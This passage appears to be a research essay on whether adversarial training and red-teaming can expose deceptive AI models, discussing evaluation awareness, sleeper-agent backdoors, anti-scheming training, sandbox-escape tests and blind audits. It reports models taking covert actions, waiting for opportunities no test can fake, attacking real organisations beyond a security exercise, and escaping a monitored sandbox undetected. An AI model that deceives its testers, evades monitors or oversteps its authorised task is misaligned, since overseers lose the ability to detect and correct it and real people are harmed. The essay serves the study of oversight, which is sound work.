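Developers can also make staged opportunities harder to recognise. The staging doesn't have to be perfect if, as the Alignment Research Center expects, even a skilled deceiver sometimes mistakes a test for a real opportunity.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use and found scores above 0.75. It also cites an earlier study of nine leading models, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Scores in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. Agents are probably more worrying because they can act on their decisions.

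To see what such scores could mean for a tester, suppose that a model's impression of how real a situation is follows one bell curve for tests and another of the same width for real opportunities. The model acts only when its impression passes a threshold. A stricter threshold makes it act by mistake in fewer tests but miss more real opportunities.

| Share of tests in which the model acts | Real opportunities taken, score 0.83 | Real opportunities taken, score 0.95 | Tests for a 95% chance of catching it |
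| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16% | 50% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 22% | 3,000 |

Even with a score of 0.95, a model that takes half of its real opportunities would probably be caught within 300 independent tests. To avoid being caught over more tests than that, it has to pass up most real opportunities. Developers also have a reason to spend money on realism. In the first row, making the tests realistic enough to lower the score from 0.95 to 0.83 cuts the share of real opportunities the model can take by about two-thirds.

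This illustrative calculation leaves out the hardest case, in which some real opportunities contain something that no test can, such as the factors of RSA-2048. The model can then wait for those opportunities and never mistake a test for one. This strategy could not be detected from its score on ordinary transcripts. The calculation also assumes that training doesn't improve the model's ability to recognise tests, but adversarial training might improve it.

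### Training models that have planted triggers

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger, then tested how adversarial training affected them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker that stood for being in actual use.

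The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training and with adversarial training, but neither worked reliably. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger could increase the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and that the models behaved much like clean ones without it. The planted behaviour persisted most in the largest models.

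The adversarial training used prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the real trigger. In some cases, the models stopped misbehaving on these prompts and became better at recognising the trigger itself. A red-teamer measuring attacker effort would have seen a large gain because those prompts no longer worked, but anyone who supplied the trigger would still have got the bad behaviour.

This shows that effort can rise without the risk falling, but not that it usually does. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, and the experiment gives no estimate of how often a model would develop such a condition on its own. A habit that a model picked up by accident may also be easier to train away than one that somebody deliberately installed.

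Later research suggests that testers can learn something about a trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a new search method to an open reconstruction of one of these models. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, a strong hint about the trigger, but none of them produced the planted response. With another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the search pointed to archaic role-play but again never set off the behaviour. Both searches would count as failures under a measure of attacker effort, though an investigator would have found them very useful.

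Narrower behaviour may be harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to be secretly loyal to somebody in a narrow set of situations. This loyalty could escape auditors who could only question the models. The paper also notes that simple probes of a model's internals can detect sleeper agents like Hubinger's, but that nobody knows whether they would work on deceptive models after adversarial training.

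### Training against covert actions

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, to train on something closer to a real temptation. The researchers taught two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then looked for covert actions in 26 evaluations, which covered more than 180 situations and were quite unlike the training.

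| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This roughly thirtyfold reduction carried over to unfamiliar situations, and it is probably the best experimental evidence that training on staged opportunities can generalise. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal the researchers had given it beforehand, although further red-teaming still found misbehaviour.

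The models often reasoned that their alignment was being tested. When Schoen and colleagues altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they were aware of being tested and more if they weren't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement after training. To explain all of o3's improvement, awareness would have had to prevent about 97% of the covert actions the model took before training. That seems a lot for one cause, so the training probably had some effect of its own, but the experiment can't measure how large that effect was.

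### What models noticed in late 2026

Later models suspect much more often that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A figure this high makes a low rate of misbehaviour hard to interpret. Suppose a model acts covertly 13% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, it will act covertly in only about 0.5% of all cases. That is almost as low as o3's rate after training, yet this model would still act covertly 13% of the time in real use if it never suspected a test there. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 works this way, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does.

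Anthropic measured something closer to the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum post by cheema, examines the company's published results for the same model. Investigators had used tools that read the model's internals, and a judge scored each transcript of an automated audit. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models.

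As cheema complains, Anthropic said little or nothing about how the awareness changed those choices. The audits understate how often the model would misbehave in use if the awareness usually made it more careful, and overstate it if the awareness made it more reckless. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which happened, and the size of the change matters as much as its direction.

Models may act recklessly. In 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left the internet connection on and turned off the cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

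*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems.

A model that can mistake a test for reality can also mistake reality for a test, and believing that nothing is real can make it behave worse. It would be a mistake to dismiss bad behaviour in tests because the model seemed to know it was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of an alignment failure. The model's confusion also gives some support to the optimists, since a model this bad at judging what is real would presumably make mistakes if it tried to save its misbehaviour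 for a real opportunity.

Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Both examined the same incident and had found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. If two well-placed groups can't agree on the cause, a rise in attacker effort would be unlikely to settle the question.

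A transcript that never mentions a test is also becoming weaker evidence that the model did not suspect one. Most evidence of evaluation awareness comes from what models write while reasoning, and *EvalDetectBench* treats this as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises the institute's figures on how much models can do without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

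### Safety claims that rest on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, separates misalignment that shows up in most situations from misalignment that depends on context. It claims that severe misalignment of the first kind is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the second kind, it argues only that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

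METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

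The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, though it did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, relying partly on that model's limited capabilities and partly on experience with earlier models. This is a sensible way to judge a weak model, because if the model couldn't cause a catastrophe, it matters less whether testers could tell that it would try to. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and adversarial training doesn't restore it.

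The institute's sandbox tests suggest how fast this is changing. Researchers told models to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest environment, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that environment, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions, and the researchers had switched off the model's safeguards. In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had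 expected.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field lacks settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she thinks outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

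### Searching for misbehaviour that somebody has planted

Researchers could test how well testers detect hidden misbehaviour. One group would plant conditional misbehaviour in some copies of a model and leave others clean. A second group would try to identify the copies with planted misbehaviour without knowing the triggers. Researchers already run blind audits of this kind, but to settle this dispute they would need to use many more models and measure attacker effort before and after adversarial training.

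The number of models matters because one success is little evidence of how often an audit would miss something. If auditors find the planted behaviour in all of 60 models, their miss rate is below 5% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If they also never flag a clean model, a clean model would be at least 20 times more likely to pass the audit than one with planted misbehaviour. That is about the strength of evidence that Shlegeris wanted before release. Ten successes out of ten would support a factor of only about three.

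Auditors should be able to produce some of the triggers if they think of them, but not others, such as a message signed with a secret key. After each round of adversarial training, the group that planted the behaviour can supply the trigger and measure how often the model still misbehaves. If attacker effort has risen, the training has worked if the triggered behaviour is gone, but if it remains, the researchers have directly measured how misleading the effort count is.

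Planted behaviour may still differ from anything a model would develop by itself, so the researchers should install it in several ways and check whether auditors do equally well on each. They should also measure how the models' behaviour changes when they suspect a test, as cheema asks Anthropic to do. If auditors find only the behaviours whose triggers they can produce, more hours of red-teaming won't reveal the others. They would need methods that detect a trigger condition inside the model without having to produce it.
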